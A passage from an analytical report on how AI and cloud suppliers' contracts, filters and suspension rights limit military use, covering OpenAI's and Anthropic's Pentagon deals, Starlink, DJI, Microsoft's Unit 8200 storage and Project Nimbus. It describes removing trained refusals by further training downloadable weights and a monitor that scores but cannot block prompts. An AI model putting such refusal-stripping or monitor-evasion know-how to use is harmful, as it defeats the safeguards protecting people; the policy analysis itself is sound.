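Howard and Versweyveld's other argument comes from Supreme Court cases. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railroad had given a couple free lifetime passes in 1871 to settle an injury claim. Congress later banned free passes, and the Court let the railroad stop honoring the couple's. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favorable accounting rules to savings institutions that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished the rules. The contracts required compliance with "all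 applicable statutes", and they say the Court took this to include statutes passed later.

These cases are weaker evidence than the missing clause. The railroad's promise failed because Congress had made it illegal to keep. With OpenAI's contract, the worry is that the Pentagon might loosen a directive and then claim the new freedom, but it could still legally follow the old, stricter rule. A buyer can promise to do less than the law allows, as it does whenever it accepts a software license with a cap on users. The government lost *Winstar* because, although it could change the rules, it had taken on the risk of the change and was liable for breach.

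So the Pentagon could have agreed to a freeze, or at least to pay for breaking one. The published text suggests that it did not, because the ban on directing autonomous weapons refers to law and policy without any date. The only dated authority is Directive 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023", and a court would ask why the drafters dated only that reference. The years in the names of the surveillance statutes don't help OpenAI, since they only show when Congress passed them.

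Howard and Versweyveld dismiss the dated sentence as merely describing the directive. This seems too quick, because under it any use of AI in autonomous systems "must undergo" rigorous testing, and "must" in a contract normally creates a duty. But even on a generous reading, the sentence would fix only the testing requirement. Whether a human has to control the weapon would still depend on current policy, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom they quote, notes that the department can change its policies "whenever it wants".

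Mulligan's account of what OpenAI meant might matter if a court found the text ambiguous, though it shows only one side's intention. The unpublished parts of the agreement may contain a proper freezing clause. An assessor with access to the full text should look for wording such as "as in force on the date of signature, whether or not later amended".

### Bans that stand alone and bans that refer to law

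A contract might forbid using the model to direct a weapon where policy requires human control, or it might forbid using the model in any strike that a person has not approved. If policy did not require human control for a drone mission, a strike that no person approved could satisfy the first clause but would break the second.

The buyer's lawyers are the first to interpret either sentence. When a limit refers to law, they rely on statutes and directives, some of which their own department wrote. They interpret a free-standing ban from wording that both parties agreed on, which a new directive does not alter.

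The difference matters even more when someone alleges a breach. To prove that the department broke a lawful-use limit, a supplier has to show that the use was illegal. inrearkansas argues that an "arguably illegal" use is not a breach, and that very little in national security is definitely illegal because courts have decided so few cases. One of the post's examples is a fleet of autonomous drones stationed around the world with orders to attack a country's leader if the software judges that this would serve American interests. The former CIA lawyer thinks this should be illegal but expects that the department could defend it. Getting a ruling would be hard, since a court might find that nobody had yet been harmed or that the question belonged to the elected branches.

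With the free-standing ban, the supplier needs to prove only that nobody approved the strike. The strike's lawfulness doesn't come into it.

Free-standing bans can be vague too. Anthropic's two exceptions depended on the words "mass" and "fully", and a dispute over how many people make surveillance "mass" could last as long as one over the Fourth Amendment. A free-standing ban helps only if its drafters base it on facts that someone can check, such as whether an approval was given or how many people a search covered.

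The former CIA lawyer prefers limits based on procedure. Suppliers could review new kinds of use and withdraw their product from bad ones, and a person would have to take a meaningful part in decisions about weapons. Unlike a list of bans, a procedure can deal with a use that nobody imagined at signing. But supplier review would require the military to show a company its plans, and the Pentagon has objected to giving suppliers that kind of power.

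### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case for lawful-use clauses can be put in four steps.

1. Decisions about force belong to officials whom voters can remove and whom Congress and the courts can check.
2. Nobody elected the supplier, and it does not answer to the public for how a war goes.
3. The law already limits what the military may do, so any further limit is a policy choice about lawful force, and elected officials should make it.
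4. Armed forces cannot plan around a tool if a company may withdraw permission in the middle of an operation.

OpenAI accepts much of this. Altman told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and the company says a good outcome requires AI developers to work closely with "the democratic process".

The evidence for the fourth step is a Washington Post report, cited by Tillipman, that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic told the military to stop. But this supports a rule against sudden withdrawal. A ban that both sides sign at the start lets commanders know what they can't plan on, and the officials who signed it have made the choice themselves. The objection is stronger against the procedural limits that inrearkansas recommends, under which a company would judge new uses one at a time. Limits that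 leave a supplier the most discretion are the hardest to defend on democratic grounds, although they are also the hardest for government lawyers to interpret away.

The third step is the weak one because it assumes that lawmakers considered these uses and decided to permit them. In most cases they have not considered them, and Senator Warren's office notes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The first step also depends on Congress being able to check the department, which is hard when members have not seen the contracts.

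The case for supplier limits has three main premises.

1. Law lags behind what models can do. Lawmakers wrote the surveillance statutes before one program could build profiles of millions of people from purchased records.
2. Models are unreliable in ways that their developers may understand better than the buyer does.
3. A seller may choose its terms, and a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere.

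Unreliability is a good reason to keep a model away from weapons until tests show that it works. OpenAI says it stayed out of classified work at first because its safeguards weren't ready. Limits of this kind should expire as test results improve. A ban on surveillance has to rest on the gap in the law instead, because a more accurate model would make profiling residents easier.

Sellers are free to choose their terms, so a limit they set is legitimate, but it may still be unwise or short-lived. Google promised in 2018 not to build weapons and dropped the promise in 2025. A company could also set a foolish limit, and the public would have no vote on it.

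Altman expects competition to weaken limits. He told staff that at least one rival, probably xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". If so, one supplier's ban mostly determines whose model the government uses. But competition also weakens the Pentagon's complaint about a private veto. With eight companies on its classified networks, no single supplier can stop a lawful operation for long, and Stanley has said that avoiding dependence on one vendor was a priority. A supplier's limit is most dangerous to the military when no other supplier can replace it, which is also when the limit does the most to prevent the prohibited use.

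Tillipman and the former CIA lawyer both want Congress to settle these questions by statute, but Congress had made little progress by late April, when Axios reported on the Google deal. Until it acts, the terms depend on private bargaining and occasional public pressure. That pressure improved OpenAI's surveillance terms within days because the company had published them. Other suppliers may now have less reason to be open, since the D.C. Circuit has backed the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicizing disputes with the department.

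## Checking what the supplier still controls after delivery

A contract term has no effect until someone reads it, interprets it and acts on it. A technical control such as a filter can block a request without those steps, so it may hold where a lawful-use clause would not. Whether the supplier still has such a control depends mostly on how it delivered the product.

| Form of delivery | Example | What can technically stop a forbidden use | What the supplier can still change |
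|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware sold outright | DJI drones | Restrictions built in at the factory, until the owner removes them | Future sales, and updates that the owner chooses to install |
| Downloadable model weights | Meta's Llama | Trained refusals, until a user trains them away | Future releases only |
| Model installed on systems the supplier doesn't run | Anthropic's Claude Gov | Trained refusals | New versions, if the customer accepts them |
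| Service the supplier runs | SpaceX's Starlink | Refusals, filters and a cutoff | Anything, unless the contract gives that control away |

### Hardware sold outright

DJI, a Chinese company, makes most of the world's small camera drones. In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, DJI said that it opposed military use of its products and that its distributors had to agree not to sell them to customers who clearly planned to use them militarily. Days later it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company wanted to help ensure nobody used its drones in combat.

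Both armies kept flying DJI's drones. Soldiers used the Mavic models to find targets, correct artillery fire and drop grenades, and they got new ones through dealers and volunteers in other countries. In 2023 Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said his country was buying about 60% of the Mavics sold worldwide.

DJI had some technical control over its drones, which carried software that kept them out of restricted areas such as airports. When Ukraine asked the company in March 2022 to block drones flown by Russian forces, DJI answered that it couldn't switch off individual aircraft. It offered to close all of Ukraine to its drones, but warned that this would ground Ukrainian ones too and would not be fully effective. Programmers in Russia later distributed altered software that removed the built-in restrictions.

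A chip maker has even less control. Biddle cites a New York Times report from August 2026 on fully autonomous drones whose guidance software runs on Nvidia chips. A processor runs whatever program its owner loads, and recognizing a tank takes much the same arithmetic as recognizing a bicycle.

A hardware seller that objects to a use can withhold the next shipment. This may make new drones more expensive or slower to arrive, but it doesn't ground the ones already at the front.

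### Downloadable weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model without contacting its developer.

Reuters reported on November 1, 2024 that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Llama, whose license prohibited military use. The six researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science. They further trained an early version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended ChatBIT for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions.

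Meta called the use unauthorized. It also said that one outdated American model hardly mattered beside what China was spending on AI, and days later it made its exception for US defense agencies. Meta's point about spending was reasonable, but it had no stronger response available because the researchers had their own copy of the model, so Meta could not close an account or inspect traffic.

A downloadable model carries its trained refusals with it. The developer trains the model on examples of forbidden requests paired with refusals, and rewards it for declining. The refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Someone who has the weights can train the model further on examples in which it answers such requests, and the refusals fade while most of its other abilities remain.

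*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 31 public models refused 221 military questions written by US Army veterans. Refusal rates ranged from 26% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to 98% for one of Amazon's models. The veterans chose questions that soldiers commonly ask but that a model was likely to treat as unsafe, so the rates would be lower in everyday use. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if ordinary ones look unsuitable.

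EdgeRunner built one of its models from a downloadable OpenAI model that refused 97% of the questions. Training it for military tasks barely changed that rate, but altering the weights specifically to remove refusals raised the share of questions it answered from 3% to about 70%. Refusals can therefore survive ordinary military customization, but a deliberate effort can remove most of them. OpenAI's promise to keep its models in the cloud cannot cover the ones it has released for download.

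### A model installed on someone else's systems

The military has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, through partners' platforms since March 2025. Claude Gov is harder to tamper with than a downloadable model because Anthropic has not published the weights. But the company has little control over a copy once it is deployed.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the following as undisputed facts. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block a prompt or change what the model does. Anthropic therefore has no technical way to enforce its usage policy on Claude Gov.

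If the officer at the transport command asks Claude Gov to rank the enemy's fuel depots, the monitor might score the prompt as risky. The model would still answer unless its training led it to refuse, and the score would go into a record that Anthropic can't open.

In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into deployed models, no technical control over them and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Although the company usually promotes its safeguards, it had a reason to stress their weakness here, because the Pentagon's case for treating it as a security risk rested largely on the idea that it had a back door into deployed models. But the government later backed away from that idea, and by August the California court had written that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". An assessor can probably rely on a supplier's lack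 of technical control when both sides of a lawsuit agree on it.

After delivery, the control a supplier retains is the model's training, which can get in a customer's way. Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These refusals were a barrier until Anthropic chose to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

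### A service the supplier runs

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gave Ukraine's forces a connection that Russia found hard to cut. They used it for ordinary communications and to control drones, some of which attacked Russian targets. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company had never intended the service to be weaponized and had taken steps to limit its use for controlling drones.

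SpaceX could do this because every Starlink terminal needs the company's network, through which SpaceX can tell roughly where the terminal is. The company can refuse service to an area or to a terminal that moves too fast, and users can't get around this by altering the software. In September 2022, Elon Musk, its chief executive, had declined a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. DJI had objected to similar use of its drones in the same war, but it had already delivered them.

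The restrictions were still incomplete. Ukrainian units kept flying some drones over Starlink, and Russian troops obtained terminals through other countries. SpaceX could switch terminals off, but it had no reliable way to tell whose they were until February 2026, when it and Ukraine introduced a list of approved terminals. They cut off unregistered ones, which disrupted Russian units.

In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. The New York Times reported the next month that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. The equipment was the same and SpaceX still ran the network, but the Pentagon now set the limits for those terminals. Microsoft kept the power to set limits on its cloud, and in 2025 used it to cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. An assessor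 therefore has to check who sets the limits on a hosted service as well as who hosts it.

### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI's classified-network agreement depends on this kind of control. As OpenAI describes it, the Pentagon reaches the models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs the safety stack, and employees with security clearances stay "in the loop". The stack includes classifiers, which *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) describes as small models that monitor a larger one and may block some of its actions. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers and use them to verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says it is not supplying models without safety training.

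OpenAI contrasts this with other labs, which it says reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The contrast is partly fair, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two bans on Claude Gov. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it kept more power to stop a request after agreeing to "all lawful purposes" than Anthropic did while holding out for explicit bans.

But the account leaves a lot unexplained. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI still planned to build some of the technical systems that would enforce the red lines. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) noted that the company had not explained what the safety stack was, or how its experts could oversee an organization with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. "In the loop" could mean that a cleared researcher reviews every flagged request or joins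 a monthly call.

A supplier's ability to check how its model is used depends on whether it operates the software around the model and can read what that software reports. Cloud hosting alone does not ensure this. Palantir brought Claude to classified networks on Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic still could not see what users did there. On a classified network the reports would presumably be classified too, so OpenAI's ability to verify anything depends on what its cleared employees may see and whom they may tell.

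The agreement's "System Oversight" section may cover some of this, but the government redacted it in full. The documents released on xAI and Google contain no such section. This is only weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because Biddle was still waiting for the government to release their classified-network agreements.

Google's reported terms differ from OpenAI's on one point. Axios pointed out that Google reportedly has to change its filters when officials ask, whereas OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its own. A filter that the buyer can have changed on request can prevent accidents and make an official ask openly for a forbidden use, but it can't stop a use that the department is determined to have.

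Four questions would separate a working safety stack from a label:

- Who operates the machines and the filters, and does the supplier need the customer's permission to update them?
- Does a classifier block a request, or only record it?
- Who reads the alerts, and how soon?
- Can the customer have the filter changed, or get a version of the model without it?

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

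A supplier that controls its own model can also make it more compliant. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT for help prioritizing targets for drone strikes, the model declined. But the disputed text in the Pentagon's files defines the "OpenAI Mission Models", which the company was to test and refine, as models with "minimal refusal rates".

Both parties deny having agreed to this. OpenAI says the wording came from a draft and that the company rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Pentagon's technology chief, said the release may have resulted from a miscommunication and promised a full explanation, then stopped responding.

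The evidence on the other side is mostly procedural, consisting of the document both sides signed on February 6 and the government lawyer's confirmation, which was later withdrawn. The denials are specific enough to make the draft explanation more likely than a false statement by both parties, though neither has produced the signed text that would prove it.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the wording. In a March post that Glover quotes, Katrina Mulligan had written that the department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave". She may have meant only the talks about classified networks, since the draft belongs to an earlier modification.

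Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that the phrase likely refers to "little or no safeguards on the model being used". But soldiers who have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them also need a model that refuses less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which refused 95% of the veterans' questions in the test by FitzGerald and colleagues. The phrase could therefore also mean that the supplier removes most of those refusals but still trains the model to decline the few uses that its red lines forbid.

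The denials are about a phrase and don't establish how often the delivered model refuses. Only a test would show that. Someone with access could give the military version the four sample uses, each worded in several ways, and count the refusals. If the model refuses to steer an armed drone but translates intercepts, the model itself has a limit. If it does all four, any limit has to come from a filter or from the contract.

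### When a filter blocks a lawful request

Suppose an analyst asks OpenAI's model to rank bridges for a strike, and a classifier blocks the request. Striking bridges that serve an enemy's army can be lawful, and the contract allows "all lawful purposes". Tillipman asks which provision controls then.

OpenAI could answer that the contract lets the department use "the AI System" as OpenAI supplies it, including its filters. A license to use a truck for any lawful purpose doesn't oblige the maker to raise its speed limiter. The department could reply that OpenAI sold it every lawful use and is now withholding one because of a company policy, and that Hegseth's January memo told officials not to accept such restrictions.

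The contract passages OpenAI published don't resolve this, because none of them mentions the safety stack. OpenAI claims "full discretion" in its own description of the deal. Mulligan says the contract does give OpenAI control over the models and the stack. An assessor should look for the clause that grants this control, and for any clause that establishes whether it or the lawful-purposes clause takes precedence.

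Mulligan also paraphrases the department's position on refusals as "refuse whatever requests you want", so long as OpenAI did not use policies to govern operational decisions. The distinction makes sense because a refusal leaves the commander free to do the same thing with another tool and does not determine whether the operation is permitted, whereas a usage policy makes the commander's decision to go ahead a breach of contract.

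Altman's remarks to staff suggest that the government's tolerance of a supplier's safety controls depends on how good the models are. He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". The Intercept, citing CNBC, reports that he also told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract.

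While the parties argue, though, a working filter blocks the contested use and the department has to complain, whereas under a contract term alone the use goes ahead and the supplier has to complain afterward. The department could also give the list of bridges to another company's model on the same network, in which case OpenAI's filter would keep OpenAI out of the strike but would not prevent the strike.

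### Whether cloud delivery rules out weapons

There is a sound engineering reason for OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", with the model running on the device itself. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and a data center, and a drone in the last seconds of an attack may not have time to wait for a reply. The autonomous drones with Nvidia chips, for example, run their software on board.

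A model in the cloud can help choose a weapon's target even if it doesn't guide the weapon. According to Glover, an unnamed source told The Verge that much of the "kill chain", including identification, tracking and analysis, runs on large algorithms in the cloud. A model in a data center could read intercepted messages, pick out a building and return its coordinates, and an ordinary missile with no AI on board could then strike it. Central Command reportedly used Claude for "target identification" in Iran in roughly this way. Whether such a strike is autonomous depends on whether a person checks the target before launch, not on where the model runs.

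Starlink is also a counterexample to the engineering claim. Ukrainian crews steered sea drones from far away over a satellite link, so a weapon can take remote commands while the connection lasts. In principle, a program could replace the crew by relaying a cloud model's instructions over the same link. Cloud-only delivery stops a model from directing a weapon once the link fails, which is a narrower limit than OpenAI's red line against directing autonomous weapons.

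Cloud hosting does not hinder surveillance. The Verge's source said mass surveillance involves so much data that it is virtually impossible to do outside the cloud. Hosting helps limit surveillance only because it puts OpenAI's classifiers between the analyst and the model, where they could detect someone working through thousands of residents' records.

A classifier also enforces only the limits the company sets for it. OpenAI's principles leave targeting open to case-by-case approval, so its filters may be designed to allow a ranked list of bridges. An assessor who learns that a safety stack exists still needs to know which of the four sample uses it is set to block.

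## Checking whether a supplier would learn of a breach and could suspend service

A supplier's filters stop only the requests that they recognize and are set to block. When a forbidden use gets past them, the supplier can suspend service only if it learns of the breach and hasn't given up the right to do so. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all sold cloud services to Israeli state bodies, and their contracts provide an example of each condition failing.

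### What a supplier can see

When a company hosts a service, its billing records show how much storage, computing or model output a customer used, when, and in which data center. Account records show who the customer is and sometimes which unit opened the account. Engineers and salespeople learn more from talking with the customer. The customer's own files and prompts would reveal the most, but a cloud company may refuse to open them even during an investigation, because it has promised its customers privacy.

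Some uses are much easier to spot in these records than others. Storing a whole population's phone calls takes thousands of terabytes, which the supplier can see on the bill even without knowing what the files contain. A list of enemy depots ranked for a strike takes a few kilobytes, and on the bill it looks the same as a list of friendly depots ranked for resupply.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
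|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage | Which services, how much, when and where | The purpose |
| Account data | The customer, sometimes the unit | Other people using the same account |
| Contact with engineers and sales staff | Whatever the customer tells them | Whatever they don't pass on |
| Filter alerts | Requests that look forbidden | Requests that look innocent |
| Files and prompts | The request and the answer | What people did with the answer |

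A supplier may have no record of how customers use its software if they run it on their own servers. Microsoft (2025) has acknowledged that it cannot see such use. On a classified network, the records may exist, but only the supplier's employees with security clearances could see them.

### Unit 8200's store of phone calls

In August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Unit 8200 is Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

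Unit 8200 had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects on its own servers. After its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, Microsoft engineers helped build a separate area of Azure for the unit, which could then store the calls of millions of people. By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters couldn't tell how much of it belonged to the unit. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

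According to the leaked documents, the unit told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, and staff from the two sides were in daily contact. An intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but knew that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians. Both accounts could be true if local staff guessed what the data was and headquarters didn't ask them.

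In May 2025, after employee protests, Microsoft announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that Israel's Defense Ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. On August 15, nine days after the Guardian's article, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

The second review didn't examine the ministry's files either. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on September 25 that the investigators had used the company's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including records of the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith announced that the company had disabled specified subscriptions but was continuing its cybersecurity work for Israel.

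### Why the first review missed it

The second investigation reached a different result mainly because the investigators knew what to look for. The reporters had named a unit, a type of data and a country, and Microsoft found matching storage in its records. Smith thanked the Guardian and noted that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its commitments to customers.

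*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, adds that the best-informed people disclosed the least to the first review. Some of the engineers in Israel were Unit 8200 veterans. Microsoft also had a commercial reason not to press them, since +972 Magazine reported a 2023 internal estimate that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

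In the second review, Microsoft confirmed storage and AI use, but nobody opened the files, so the company never established what the recordings contained. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* notes this weakness. The digital rights group Access Now complained that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active.

Microsoft didn't need to prove what the stored files contained to act, however. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. A supplier that promises not to read its customers' files can enforce a limit by pointing to a pattern in its own records and asking the customer to explain it. The Israeli military had publicly denied that Microsoft was storing or processing data for it, which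 is hard to reconcile with the storage Microsoft found.

Microsoft told Israeli officials of its decision about six weeks after the article appeared. By then the recordings had apparently left the Netherlands. Up to 8,000 terabytes were moved in early August, within days of publication, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carried the Guardian's report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, so it could continue the surveillance without Microsoft.

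### Microsoft's changes in 2026

The inquiry then moved to Microsoft's Israeli office. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that a team from headquarters had investigated the office's work with the Defense Ministry, including use by other units. The team was looking into a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The office's head, Alon Haimovich, and several managers in its governance department left, and Microsoft France took over temporarily. Microsoft's notice, *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026), mentions no investigation and presents Haimovich's departure as a career move.

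Microsoft has also promised to review national security contracts more closely before signing and to check periodically whether the work's scope has changed. It is reviewing how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries. Employees can now report suspected misuse anonymously through an internal portal, which could get a suspicion from one office to people who can act on it, if employees trust the portal. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military* noted that Microsoft had fired five employees in connection with protests over its work for Israel.

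Microsoft probably lost business by enforcing its terms. According to Globes, Israeli defense units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google by May. The ministry's contract comes up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale.

### Project Nimbus

Amazon and Google could take over the work because they already had a contract with Israel. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, worth $1.2 billion over an initial seven years, to host data for government agencies, security services and military units. Both companies publish acceptable-use policies that forbid customers from violating others' legal rights or causing serious harm. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Google has claimed that its standard policy governs Nimbus and that the project is not aimed at classified or military work.

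In October 2025 the three outlets that had exposed the Azure store published a different account of the terms, based on leaked Finance Ministry documents that included a final version of the contract. According to the article, which The Wire republished, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms of service or they later change their policies. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. These terms amount to an "any lawful use" clause under the buyer's own law, plus a ban on suspension.

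Google disputes this account. It told Android Authority that a request for proposals doesn't reflect a final contract and that its published terms and policy still govern Nimbus, but it declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Even if the published terms apply, they may have little effect, because an Israeli government memo noted that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their terms of service to the contract. Israel's Finance Ministry called the agreements confidential but confirmed that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations" protecting Israel's vital interests. The ministry's statement supports the leaks but doesn't confirm the reported ban on suspending service.

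Google's staff had expected to have little control. The Intercept (2024) published a December 2020 email in which a company lawyer warned that Google would have to accept a "non negotiable contract" on terms that favored the government. About a month later, Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants told executives that Israeli security agencies might use its cloud in ways linked to human rights violations, according to a New York Times story carried by Deccan Herald. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a confidential report that recorded the same concern before the company signed.

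Google also set up a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances. According to a passage quoted in *Israel created a classified team inside Google*, the team would receive information from Israel that it could not share with Google. If its members learned of a use that Google's policy forbids, the people who enforce the policy might never hear of it.

The leaked documents also describe a duty for Google and Amazon to alert Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to disclose the order. Within 24 hours, the company would have to signal which country was involved by paying Israel a sum based on that country's dialing code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States. Both companies deny evading their legal obligations. If the documents are accurate, the companies must warn Israel about demands for its data but have no reported right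 to know how Israel uses their services.

In a case the Guardian reported in November 2026, Amazon apparently knew how a military customer planned to use its service. An Israeli military department called Rolling Stone had sent 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data center near Tel Aviv in early 2024. It told Amazon that it meant to use Rekognition, the company's image-analysis service, for facial recognition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. The military reportedly used the service to look for hostages as well as suspected militants, so some of the searches may not have broken Amazon's policy.

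Amazon responded that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. The Israeli military declined to comment on its contracts. Amazon may well not look at customers' images, but it has to know how much of a service each customer uses in order to charge for it. Microsoft based its suspension on such usage records. If the reports are right, the customer had also described the project to Amazon, but the contract would still have barred Amazon from cutting off the service.

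### What made the difference

| | Microsoft | Google and Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Terms on use | Standard commercial terms | Reportedly, special terms that override the standard ones |
| Suspension | Allowed, and used for some services | Reportedly banned, with penalties |
| Main source of the facts | Reporters, then company records | Reporters |
| Location of the data | Mostly the Netherlands | Data centers in Israel |
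| Known result | Some services ended and the data reportedly moved | No announced suspension |

The ban on suspension is the clearest difference, but Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands also exposed it to European law. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting service to Israel. Google and Amazon agreed to build data centers in Israel partly to keep the data away from foreign regulators. Different contract terms might therefore not have changed what any of the three companies did. EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026) reported in April that Amazon had ignored EFF's letters about Nimbus and that Google had promised answers but given no meaningful ones.

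Staff protests don't explain the difference, because employees at Google and Amazon also objected. Microsoft insiders had more effect when they talked to reporters. Some were sources for the Guardian, and their information led to the second review.

A buyer can also choose suppliers that are unable to suspend service. Google and Amazon reportedly won the Nimbus tender over Microsoft partly because they accepted Israel's conditions, so Microsoft may have kept its right to suspend partly because it lost. When Microsoft used that right, Israel had two other clouds available. If an assessor finds a strong suspension clause, the next step is to check who else could take over the work, and how quickly.

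Buyers have a reasonable argument for the ban on suspension. Nimbus serves government agencies as well as the army, and officials feared that pressure from activists might lead a company to stop selling to Israel. Cutting off every account would affect people who had nothing to do with the breach. Microsoft avoided this by disabling only some subscriptions, so a contract could allow a narrow suspension while guaranteeing that all other services continue.

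### AI on classified networks

Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether American forces had used the company's tools in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. According to Biddle, Amodei said he did not know. This fits the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see how customers use Claude Gov. In the Azure case, Microsoft could at least search billing records and emails.

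Even if Amodei had known that the planners used Claude, that alone wouldn't have shown a breach. Anthropic's ban covered fully autonomous weapons, so the company would also have needed to know whether a person approved the target. That information is in the command's records, not in the prompts. A supplier can't check compliance with a limit that depends on human approval by looking only at its own system.

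Reporters are also less likely to uncover a breach involving a particular strike. Leaked company documents revealed how much data Unit 8200 stored in Azure, but the details of a strike are mainly in classified records, and people who disclose those risk prosecution. Press reports revealed that the military was using Claude in the Iran campaign, but not which strikes it contributed to.

OpenAI may be better placed to learn of a breach, since its contract puts company engineers inside military units. But engineers who work beside a customer every day may come to share its aims, as some at Microsoft Israel apparently did. Like Google's Classified Team, they may also be barred from telling the colleagues who decide on suspensions. An assessor who can read the contract's redacted "System Oversight" section should check whether a cleared employee may report a suspected breach to the company, and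 to whom.

### Rights that would close the gap

A contract could give the supplier a reliable way to learn of breaches without letting it see military plans. Four rights would do most of the work:

- The system keeps logs of prompts, answers and accounts for a fixed period, and the customer cannot edit or delete them. The logs can stay on the classified network. Claude Gov already gives each prompt a risk score, so part of the record exists.
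- Someone acting for the supplier may audit a sample of the logs at regular intervals. If an audit needs a specific allegation first, the supplier will depend on leaks again.
- The customer gives notice before it uses the model for a new kind of work or opens it to a new agency. In the transport command's case, the notice would be due when the strike staff first asked for a target list. The contract should also say what the supplier may do in response. Rolling Stone's message to Amazon shows that notice alone may change nothing.
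- An independent reviewer with a security clearance reads the logs and the command's approval records, and tells the supplier only whether the customer broke a named limit. Neither side should be able to dismiss the reviewer alone. Covington was an outside firm, but Microsoft hired it and the ministry's files were off limits.

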